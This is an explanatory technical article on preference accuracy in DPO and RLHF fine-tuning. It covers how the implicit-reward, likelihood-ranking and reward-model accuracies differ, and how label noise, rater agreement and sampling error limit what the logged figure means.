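# Preference accuracy in preference-based fine-tuning: what it measures, why it plateaus and how to read it

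## What preference accuracy is and how it is computed

Engineers use preference accuracy when they fine-tune a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. They take a set of these pairs, score both responses in each, and compute the fraction in which the response the judge picked has the higher score. An accuracy of 0.70 means that the scores agree with the judge on 70% of pairs. Most training software prints the figure every few steps next to the loss. Because it runs from 0 to 1 and tends to go up, people easily read it as a measure of progress towards alignment.

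The word "score" is ambiguous here. Three different scores are in common use, and they can rank the same pair of responses differently at the same point in training.

### Preference pairs, reward models and RLHF

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The literature calls the model in training the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions, which here are tokens. The probability of any particular long response is tiny, so software works with natural logarithms, measured in *nats*. A difference of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, and a difference of 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000.

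Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pre-trained model learns to imitate good example responses. Preference training comes next. It uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and one labelled rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"). Human raters can supply the labels, but Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that most of the popular datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model rating the outputs of other models. Before preference training starts, developers save a frozen copy of the model, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that they can compare the model being trained (the *policy*) with its starting point.

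A label only records which response won. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links such labels to numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

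Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

A *reward model* is a network that learns to estimate the hidden scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: take the SFT model, add a linear layer on top that outputs a single number, and train it to make the observed labels as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. The loss is

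$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the preference pairs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model is only reliable on text that resembles what it saw in training, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from the reference model:

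$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the *KL divergence*. We can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over them. The true value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ (beta) is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

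### How DPO does without the reward model

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* breaks classic RLHF into collecting preference pairs, training a reward model on them, and optimising the policy against it. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which replaces the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning with one loss on the pairs. The derivation of that loss shows where the preference accuracy in a DPO log comes from.

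It starts from the RLHF objective above. For a given prompt, consider the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. Some algebra turns the RLHF objective for this prompt into

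$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different responses of 100 tokens. DPO avoids the sum by using the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

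$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and on nothing in the response, so it is the same number for both, and subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that the software can compute. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ gives each response an *implicit reward*, which is beta times the logarithm of a ratio $\rho_\theta$ between the two models' probabilities:

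$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y), \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under these rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward as the score. The *margin* is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$.

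The implicit reward omits a constant that depends on the prompt, so it can be compared only with the implicit reward of another response to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. A response with an implicit reward of 0.2 is therefore not necessarily better than a response to a different prompt with an implicit reward of −0.5. Comparisons within a pair are valid because adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the margin.

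As in RLHF, a higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because a smaller shift in log-probability produces the same reward difference. For a reward difference of 1, the policy has to shift the log-probability of one response relative to the other by 10 nats at a beta of 0.1, but only 2 nats at a beta of 0.5. *Tutorial 403*, a DPO walkthrough from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, recommends starting at 0.1 and staying between 0.05 and 0.5.

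### The three accuracies

Each accuracy below is an average over $N$ pairs, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise.

*Implicit-reward accuracy* uses the implicit reward, and it is the one that DPO software logs:

$$A_{\text{implicit}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) > \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]$$

*Likelihood-ranking accuracy* leaves the reference model out and uses the policy's own probabilities:

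$$A_{\text{likelihood}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\big[\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \geq \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

*Reward-model accuracy* uses the output of a separate reward model:

$$A_{\text{RM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\big[r_\phi(x,y_w) > r_\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

The relation between implicit-reward accuracy and likelihood-ranking accuracy becomes clearer after a small rearrangement. Both implicit rewards contain the factor beta, which is positive and can go. Splitting each log-ratio into a difference of two logarithms and moving the reference terms to the right-hand side then turns the condition for implicit-reward accuracy into

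$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \;>\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Under implicit-reward accuracy, a pair counts as correct when the chosen response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since the start of training. Only likelihood-ranking accuracy measures whether the chosen response is now the more likely of the two. A policy could improve its relative odds on every pair, reach an implicit-reward accuracy of 100%, and still give most of the rejected responses a higher probability than the chosen ones.

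Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average likelihood per token in only about half of the training pairs. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) repeats the point in its account of the field, stating that DPO often violates the likelihood ranking.

Which of the two measures deserves more attention is debatable. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider likelihood ranking more important in practice because users receive samples from the policy, not from the ratio of policy to reference. That reasoning seems right but limited. They use ranking accuracy to study what the algorithms do and decline to recommend it as a measure of model quality. DPO also wasn't designed to make every chosen response more likely than the rejected one. Its optimum, $\pi^*$,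 reweights the reference model, so if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response and the reward difference is small, the ideal policy favours the rejected response too.

Reward-model accuracy differs from the preference accuracy logged in DPO because in RLHF the reward model and the policy are separate networks. A team can measure reward-model accuracy before training the policy, and the result on a given set of pairs stays the same as the policy changes, unless someone retrains the reward model. An accuracy of 72% in an RLHF paper therefore describes the reward model, while 0.72 in a DPO log describes the policy being trained.

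### A worked pair

In an invented example, the prompt is a question about how to descale a kettle. The chosen response is a careful answer of 150 tokens, and the rejected response is a hastier one of 100. Beta is 0.1. The reference model assigns a log-probability of −120 to the chosen response and −100 to the rejected one. Partway through DPO training, the policy assigns them −125 and −115.

| Quantity | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
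|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability (nats) | −120 | −100 | −20 |
| Policy log-probability (nats) | −125 | −115 | −10 |
| Change since the start (nats) | −5 | −15 | +10 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Length (tokens) | 150 | 100 | +50 |
| Policy log-probability per token | −0.83 | −1.15 | +0.32 |
| Reference log-probability per token | −0.80 | −1.00 | +0.20 |

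The pair counts as correct by implicit reward because the chosen response's reward, −0.5, is higher than the rejected response's, −1.5. The margin is 1.0, which under Bradley-Terry means a 73% chance that a rater would pick the chosen response. The loss on the pair is 0.313.

The policy still ranks the pair incorrectly by likelihood, because the rejected response is 10 nats more probable than the chosen one, a factor of about 22,000. The gap was 20 nats under the reference model, so DPO has halved it, and the pair counts as correct in the logged accuracy. For the chosen response to become more probable, the policy would have to make up the full 20 nats. Each nat adds 0.1 to the margin, so the margin would have to exceed 2.0, which corresponds to a loss below 0.127.

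A third way to score the pair is by per-token log-probability, which is each response's log-probability divided by its length. After DPO, the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one (−0.83 versus −1.15), so the pair counts as correct. It was also correct under the reference model (−0.80 versus −1.00), so DPO only widened the gap, from 0.20 to 0.32.

Reward-model accuracy can't be computed from these numbers because it depends on the output of a separate network. If a reward model scored the preferred answer 2.1 and the rejected answer 1.4, the pair would count as correct for that metric, regardless of the probabilities the policy assigned to the two answers.

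The log-probability of the chosen response has also fallen by 5 nats, so the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write it than the reference model is. The loss on this pair has still dropped from 0.693 to 0.313, and the pair counts as correct, because the log-probability of the rejected response fell further and the margin depends only on the difference between the two changes.

For these four log-probabilities, changing beta would change the rewards and the loss but not whether the pair counts as correct. At a beta of 0.5, the implicit rewards become −2.5 and −7.5 and the margin becomes 5.0. The tutorial from Thinking Machines runs a similar check in code on two made-up pairs. As beta goes from 0.05 to 0.1 to 0.5, the average margin rises from 0.0625 to 0.125 to 0.625 and the loss falls from 0.662 to 0.633 to 0.431, while the accuracy stays at 1.00. Accuracy depends only on the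 sign of the margin, so a margin of 0.001 counts as much as one of 5. In a real run, beta does affect accuracy, because it changes which policy the training arrives at.

### Length normalisation

Dividing log-probability by length changes the worked pair from wrong to correct, which reflects a general effect of length. Each further token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one, so long responses tend to have low log-probabilities regardless of quality. Chosen responses are also usually longer than rejected ones, according to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite. Together, these tendencies lower likelihood-ranking accuracy.

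Chen and colleagues report both versions of likelihood-ranking accuracy for released models on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model trained with DPO, scores 42% on raw likelihood and 54% on likelihood per token. Google's Gemma-7B-IT scores 40% and 54%. The two versions differ by 12 to 14 points for these models, so a likelihood-ranking accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

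Researchers disagree about which version to use. Meng and colleagues favour the per-token average because it is approximately the quantity that guides generation, citing its use in beam search (a decoding method that keeps several candidate responses and ranks them) and in multiple-choice tests. Chen and colleagues report both versions but doubt that the normalised one means much in practice, since nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood. Their doubt seems justified for ordinary sampling, because the model draws one token after another and the probability of a particular response is the raw product of its token probabilities. The per-token average is better seen as a measure of how likely the tokens in a text typically are under the model.

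Implicit reward is less affected by this problem, because the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities are summed over the same tokens, so most of the length effect cancels in the subtraction. Some of it remains, because a longer response has more tokens on which the two models can differ, and small differences add up.

SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues propose, builds the normalisation into training. Its reward is

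$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the length in tokens. There is no reference model, and the loss demands that the chosen response lead by at least a target margin $\gamma$. The authors report that without the division by length the model learned to write longer and worse responses: whenever the chosen response is the longer one, training has to inflate the probability of long sequences to get it ahead. For SimPO, accuracy on the training reward and per-token likelihood ranking are the same thing, so a reward accuracy from a SimPO run is not comparable with one from a DPO run. Nor are the betas. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, some twenty times the usual DPO setting, because a per-token average is a much smaller number than a sum over the whole response.

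### What the training logs contain

For each pair, DPO software uses four numbers, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The code that Lambert reproduces from the original implementation computes the loss from these numbers, then computes the two implicit rewards separately for logging and excludes them from the gradient calculation. Accuracy is counted from these rewards, so the optimiser never acts on it.

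People often encounter the metric in TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face. The table compares the names in *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's reference page for DPO, with those in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Thinking Machines' guide for Tinker.

| Quantity | TRL | Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | `loss` | `dpo_loss` |
| Implicit-reward accuracy | `rewards/accuracies` | `accuracy` |
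| Average margin | `rewards/margins` | `margin` |
| Average implicit reward, chosen | `rewards/chosen` | `chosen_reward` |
| Average implicit reward, rejected | `rewards/rejected` | `rejected_reward` |
| Log-probability, chosen | `logps/chosen` | not in the guide's list |
| Log-probability, rejected | `logps/rejected` | not in the guide's list |

Neither list includes likelihood-ranking accuracy. The two `logps` values in TRL are averages, so they don't show in how many individual pairs the chosen response is the more likely one. The TRL page describes them as the average log-probability of the tokens in a completion, which could mean a per-token figure or a total per response averaged over the batch. The two can be distinguished by size, since responses of about a hundred tokens have totals around −100 and per-token averages around −1.

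TRL also logs `mean_token_accuracy`, the share of tokens in the chosen response that match the model's top prediction. It does not measure how the model ranks the chosen and rejected responses.

The Tinker guide with the sample log correctly defines `accuracy` as the accuracy of the implicit reward model on the preference dataset. A newer version, also titled *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, shortens this to "how often the model prefers the chosen response". Most people would take that to mean that the model is more likely to write the chosen response, and the worked pair above shows how wrong that reading can be.

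The sample log in the earlier guide is a useful thing to practise on. It comes from step 50, about 8% of the way through a run:

| Metric | Value |
|---|---|
| `accuracy` | 0.568627 |
| `dpo_loss` | 0.683825 |
| `chosen_reward` | 0.053621 |
| `rejected_reward` | 0.032152 |
| `margin` | 0.002147 |
| `num_pairs` | 255 |

The accuracy is 145 out of 255 pairs. The loss is barely below 0.693, its value before training, so the policy has hardly changed. If beta was 0.1, as in the guide's example command, the log-probability of the chosen responses has risen by about 0.54 nats on average, and that of the rejected ones by about 0.32.

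The logged margin looks wrong. It is 0.0021, but the gap between the two rewards is 0.0215. The loss supports the larger figure. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the average loss over a batch can't be lower than the loss at the average margin. An average margin of 0.0021 would put the loss at 0.692 or more, but the logged loss is 0.684. An average margin of 0.0215 allows any loss from 0.682 up, which fits. Most likely the software multiplied the logged margin by beta one time too many. The margins are right in the company's later tutorial, so the error may be limited to an old version, but it is worth checking the margin in any unfamiliar log by subtracting one reward from the other.

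### The value at step zero

At the start of a normal DPO run, the policy and the reference model are the same network. TRL and Tinker both use the initial policy as the reference by default. Every probability ratio is then 1, so every implicit reward and every margin is 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

A model that has learned nothing ties on every pair, so its accuracy depends entirely on how the software counts ties. A Hugging Face page describes `rewards/accuracies` as the proportion of examples in which the chosen response's reward "is higher than" the rejected one's. An older version of the page and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* on the DPO script both use the sign ">". This strict comparison counts ties as wrong, so the model gets an accuracy of 0 rather than the 0.5 one might expect from chance. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.loss.loss_functions* describes the metric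 in the NeMo RL library the same way, as the fraction of examples "where chosen response has higher reward".

In practice the first logged value can land somewhere between 0 and about 0.5. Two runs of the same network on the same text may differ in the last decimal places, for instance because of numerical precision or the way the software batches the text, and a difference of that size is enough to break a tie in either direction. Software that averages over a logging interval also mixes the first batch with later ones. So when accuracy climbs from 0.1 to 0.55 over the first few steps, much of the climb may be ties turning into non-ties. A low first value does not mean that the labels are the wrong way round. (If the user did supply a different reference model, there are no ties to begin with, and the first value reflects real differences between the two models.)

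Ties rarely affect likelihood-ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues define it with ≥, which counts ties as correct, but two different responses of any length almost never have exactly the same probability. At step zero, it equals the reference model's ranking accuracy. Using ≥ in the implicit-reward formula would instead give every DPO run a perfect score at step zero.

### Training pairs, held-out pairs and the model's own text

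Software can compute accuracy on the pairs that the model trains on or on *held-out pairs*, which the developers set aside for measurement. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.dpo* (2025) logs the two separately, under `train` and `validation`. On screen, it prints only the loss for a training step but both loss and accuracy for a validation run. Its `val_at_start` setting runs validation before the first update, when all the pairs tie. TRL records the same metrics in training and evaluation, but it can evaluate only if the user supplies a second dataset, so without one the log contains only training accuracies.

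During the first pass through the data, training accuracy is close to a held-out measurement, though noisy, because the software scores each batch before the model trains on it. With 255 pairs, as in the Tinker log, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. From the second pass on, the model has already trained on every pair, so training accuracy can rise through memorisation alone.

Training data can also leak into a held-out set. According to the older TRL page, when a prompt has several responses, the dataset repeats the prompt on several rows. Splitting such a dataset at random by row will put some of the same prompts, and perhaps some of the same responses, in both the training and held-out sets. Splitting by prompt avoids this.

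The pairs, whether held-out or used for training, are fixed text that existed before the measurement. A response is *on-policy* if the current policy produced it and *off-policy* if it came from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model. For some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a small ranking model, and kept the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. They call this "closer to" on-policy, which is accurate because the pairs are on-policy at step zero but become more off-policy with every update. Other datasets are off-policy from the start. According to Lambert, the chosen responses used for two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, came from Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones came from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

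This is also why a DPO log does not contain the KL divergence, although the implicit reward divided by beta is the log-ratio in the KL formula. The KL divergence is the average of that log-ratio over fresh samples from the policy, while the logged rewards are averaged over the dataset's responses. A KL divergence is never negative, but the average over the dataset's responses can be, as in the worked pair, where both log-ratios are negative.

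Most people who train a model want to know how good its own responses are. They usually measure this with the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a comparison model's. Chen and colleagues call human judges the gold standard but note that they are expensive, so the judge is often another language model. AlpacaEval 2, one of the benchmarks that Meng and colleagues use, has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo both writes the comparison responses and judges the results. One version of the score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. On that version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 26.0% before Meng and colleagues trained it with DPO and 40.3% afterward.

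Computing preference accuracy only requires the model to assign probabilities to existing text, which takes little enough compute to do at every step, whereas computing a win rate requires it to generate responses. A policy can rank the two kettle answers correctly by every definition above and still, when a user asks the question, write a third answer that appears in no dataset and isn't covered by any of these accuracy measurements.

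## What level of accuracy to expect

If a DPO run's accuracy climbs to 0.70 and stays there, training may have stalled, or accuracy may have little room to improve because many of the labels are unreliable. The accuracy curve looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how noisy the labels are and how many pairs the accuracy was measured on. The reference model also limits likelihood-ranking accuracy.

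### Label noise

Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels point to the worse response and that the model ranks a share $a$ of the pairs correctly. A pair counts as correct when the model and the label are both right, and also when they are both wrong. If the label errors fall at random, the measured accuracy is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If a quarter of the labels are flipped, a model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, and a perfect model scores 0.75. When a fraction $e$ of the labels are flipped, the highest expected score is $1-e$, and a one-point improvement in true accuracy raises the logged accuracy by $1-2e$ points, which is half a point in this example.

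Solving for $a$ gives $(A_{\text{measured}} - e)/(1-2e)$. The table applies this to a log that reads 0.70.

| Share of flipped labels | Ceiling | True accuracy behind a measured 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

So an accuracy of 0.70 can come from a mediocre model tested on clean labels or a perfect model tested on poor ones. Near the bottom of the table, a small error in the estimate of $e$ makes a large difference.

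Preference training usually assumes, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) spells out, that for each pair some share $p$ of the population prefers the first response, and that one annotator's label is a random draw from that population. Under this assumption no label is a mistake, so none is "flipped", but accuracy still has a ceiling. A model does best by picking the majority's favourite, which matches a random person's label with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. If half of the pairs split people 90 to 10 and the other half 60 to 40, the ceiling is 0.75.

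The loss has a corresponding minimum. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) splits the expected Bradley-Terry loss into a constant that depends only on the data and a term for the distance between the model's preference probabilities and the population's. Training can reduce only the second term. If every pair splits people 75 to 25, the constant is 0.562. A held-out loss close to that, with an accuracy close to 0.75, would mean that the model has learned what it can from these labels.

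The simple formula can be misleading because real label errors cluster on hard pairs, where the model also tends to go wrong. If 5% of the labels are flipped in one half of a dataset and 45% in the other, a model that ranks all of the first half and 80% of the second correctly has a true accuracy of 0.90 and a measured accuracy of 0.74. The formula would convert that 0.74 into a true accuracy of 0.98. It helps to split the held-out pairs by how clear the preference was. A model near its ceiling does well on the clear pairs and poorly on the contested ones, whereas a model that scores 0.70 even on the clear pairs can still improve.

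Raters' errors can also be systematic. If raters reliably pick the longer answer even when it is worse, a model can learn that habit and score above $1-e$. The ceiling applies only to errors that can't be predicted from the text of the responses.

### How often raters agree

$e$ is usually estimated from published agreement rates, which are lower than the ceiling because both raters can err. Two raters with independent error rates of $e$ agree on a share $(1-e)^2 + e^2$ of the pairs. An agreement rate of 80% therefore implies an $e$ of about 0.11 and a ceiling of about 0.89, while a rate of 68% implies an $e$ of 0.20 and a ceiling of 0.80.

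The 68% figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored personal details and one without. Ten of them repeated some of their judgements three days later and picked the same response in 51 of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had first called a response "much better" (73.9%) than "slightly better" (58.6%).

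A reward model trained on the clear preferences in that study reached 72.8%, which is close to the raters' 73.9% agreement but still below the ceiling on measured accuracy. An agreement of 73.9% implies an $e$ of about 0.15 and a ceiling of 0.85, and the formula then puts the model's true accuracy at roughly 0.83. These estimates are loose because only 46 of the repeated judgements began as clear preferences. One standard error in either direction moves the ceiling to 0.79 or 0.89. The scale also offered "about the same", so some mismatches may be moves to a tie rather than reversals, in which case the labels are cleaner than this calculation suggests.

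People disagree for reasons that have little to do with carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual annotations in two datasets and found that annotators favoured different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs on which every annotator had only a slight preference. In samples of the disputed pairs, differences over how long an answer should be played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%. More careful annotation would not remove disagreements like those over length, which supports treating a label as a draw from a population. Margins don't reliably identify the contested pairs, because standard reward models gave them reward differences similar to those on pairs where people agreed.

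Some agreement figures describe data that the developers have already cleaned. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for about 40,000 pairs. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more.) They collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The same procedure gave 0.878 on the previous dataset in the series, HelpSteer2-Preference. Zhang and colleagues kept every annotation in HelpSteer2 and got 0.389, although they used separate helpfulness scores rather than direct comparisons. Cleaning raises the accuracy a model can reach on held-out pairs from the cleaned dataset, but it doesn't reduce disagreement among users.

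*LegalRewardBench* (2026) contains 1,331 verified pairs of legal answers. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs (fewer than 70), humans agreed with each other about 80% of the time.

Labels from a language model contain different errors from human labels. The three models in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) agreed with humans about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time. The models evidently share some preferences that people don't, and a policy can gain accuracy by learning them. Other judge errors are noise to the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, picked the second response more than 60% of the time although the order was random, and the policy can't infer that order from the text of a response.

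Polling several judges and keeping only unanimous verdicts seems to make labels match human preferences more often. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, the language models' labels matched the human consensus on 77.4% of pairs when three judges were unanimous and on 57.9% when they split two to one. However, each group had at most 50 pairs, so the standard error of that difference is at least 9 points.

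Automatic estimates of label noise need more caution. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, to several well-known datasets. Cleanlab flagged 6% of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, 39% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% of Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which consists of Reddit replies. Nobody checked the flagged samples by hand. The paper also treats preference as a score for a single response, so a good response that lost to a better one can look mislabelled. If the SHP estimate were correct, it would cap accuracy at 52%.

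### Accuracies in recent work

Most published held-out accuracy figures are for reward models. The labels set the same ceiling for DPO's implicit reward on the same pairs, though a policy may not get as close to it.

*DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models on pairs from a public arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers. With ties excluded, a proprietary model picked the answer users preferred in 71.5% to 87.5% of cases, depending on the subject, and a public one did so in 57.3% to 70.8%. Both did best on mathematics, where answers are often plainly right or wrong. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and regard an older benchmark, RewardBench, as nearly saturated because the top models exceed 95%. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used UltraFeedback to train reward models based on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google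 model.

| Source | Test pairs | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 291 clear human preferences | 72.8% (existing reward models: 58.8% on average) |
| *DualEval* | Arena pairs, coding | 73.9% and 57.3% |
| *DualEval* | Arena pairs, mathematics | 87.5% and 70.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | RM-Bench | 82.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | JudgeBench | 73.7% |
| Qi and colleagues | UltraFeedback, labels from GPT-4 | 88% |

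An accuracy of 0.70 is ordinary for human judgements of open-ended answers but would be poor on UltraFeedback, where a model with 2 billion parameters can reach 0.88. No single threshold separates good runs from bad ones across datasets, so a claim of "85% preference accuracy" is hard to interpret without knowing who labelled the pairs and whether the difficult ones were removed.

### Sampling error

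An accuracy measured on $N$ independent pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{A(1-A)/N}$$

At an accuracy of 0.70, the standard error is about 2 percentage points on 500 pairs and 8 points on a batch of 32. About 95% of readings fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a model whose accuracy stays at 0.70 will mostly produce batch readings between 0.54 and 0.86. Averaging 20 such batches reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,100 pairs.

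The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten pairs built from the same prompt carry less information than ten pairs from different prompts, so the true error is larger than the formula gives when pairs share a prompt.

Comparing two checkpoints on the same held-out pairs is more precise than their individual standard errors suggest, because most pairs come out the same way both times and only those that changed affect the difference. If $n_+$ pairs went from wrong to right and $n_-$ from right to wrong, the accuracy changed by $(n_+ - n_-)/N$. If there is no real difference between the checkpoints, the standard error of that change is about $\sqrt{n_+ + n_-}/N$. Suppose 30 of 500 pairs improved and 20 got worse. Accuracy rose by 2 points with a standard error of 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Treating the two accuracies as separate samples would have put the standard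 error at 2.9 points. This calculation requires the result for each pair, which a logged average doesn't provide.

### The reference model's ranking

Label noise and sampling error affect all three accuracies. Likelihood-ranking accuracy also depends on the starting policy. Chen and colleagues measured it for a range of open models in 2024 and found that most of the preference-tuned ones scored below 60% on common datasets. The table gives more striking figures, the per-token version of this accuracy for two models before and after DPO.

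| Test data | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Tulu-2-7B before | Tulu-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 49.5% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| SHP | 43.9% | 42.5% | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| AlpacaFarm | 54.5% | 54.3% | 53.2% | 53.4% |

No score moved by more than 1.4 points. The developers didn't necessarily train the models on these datasets, so the comparison is better evidence of how far preference training carries over to other data than of how well the models fit their training data. The paper's figures for UltraFeedback are much lower, at 1% to 4%, but there a model has to put four responses in exactly the right order, which guessing would achieve 4% of the time.

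How high could the figure have been? The first section's formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives an answer. Dividing its probability for the chosen response by its probability for the rejected one removes $Z(x)$, and Bradley-Terry turns the reward difference into the odds among raters. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer the chosen response, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

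The *idealised ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs for which this ratio exceeds 1. Let $c$ be the rejected response's head start under the reference model in nats, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$. The ideal policy ranks the pair correctly when

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} > c$$

For the kettle answers, $c$ is 20 and beta is 0.1, so the careful answer becomes more probable only if the log-odds among raters exceed 2, which means that more than 88% of them must prefer it. If three raters in four do, perfect training makes up only 11 of the 20 nats, and the hasty answer stays more probable even though training worked as intended.

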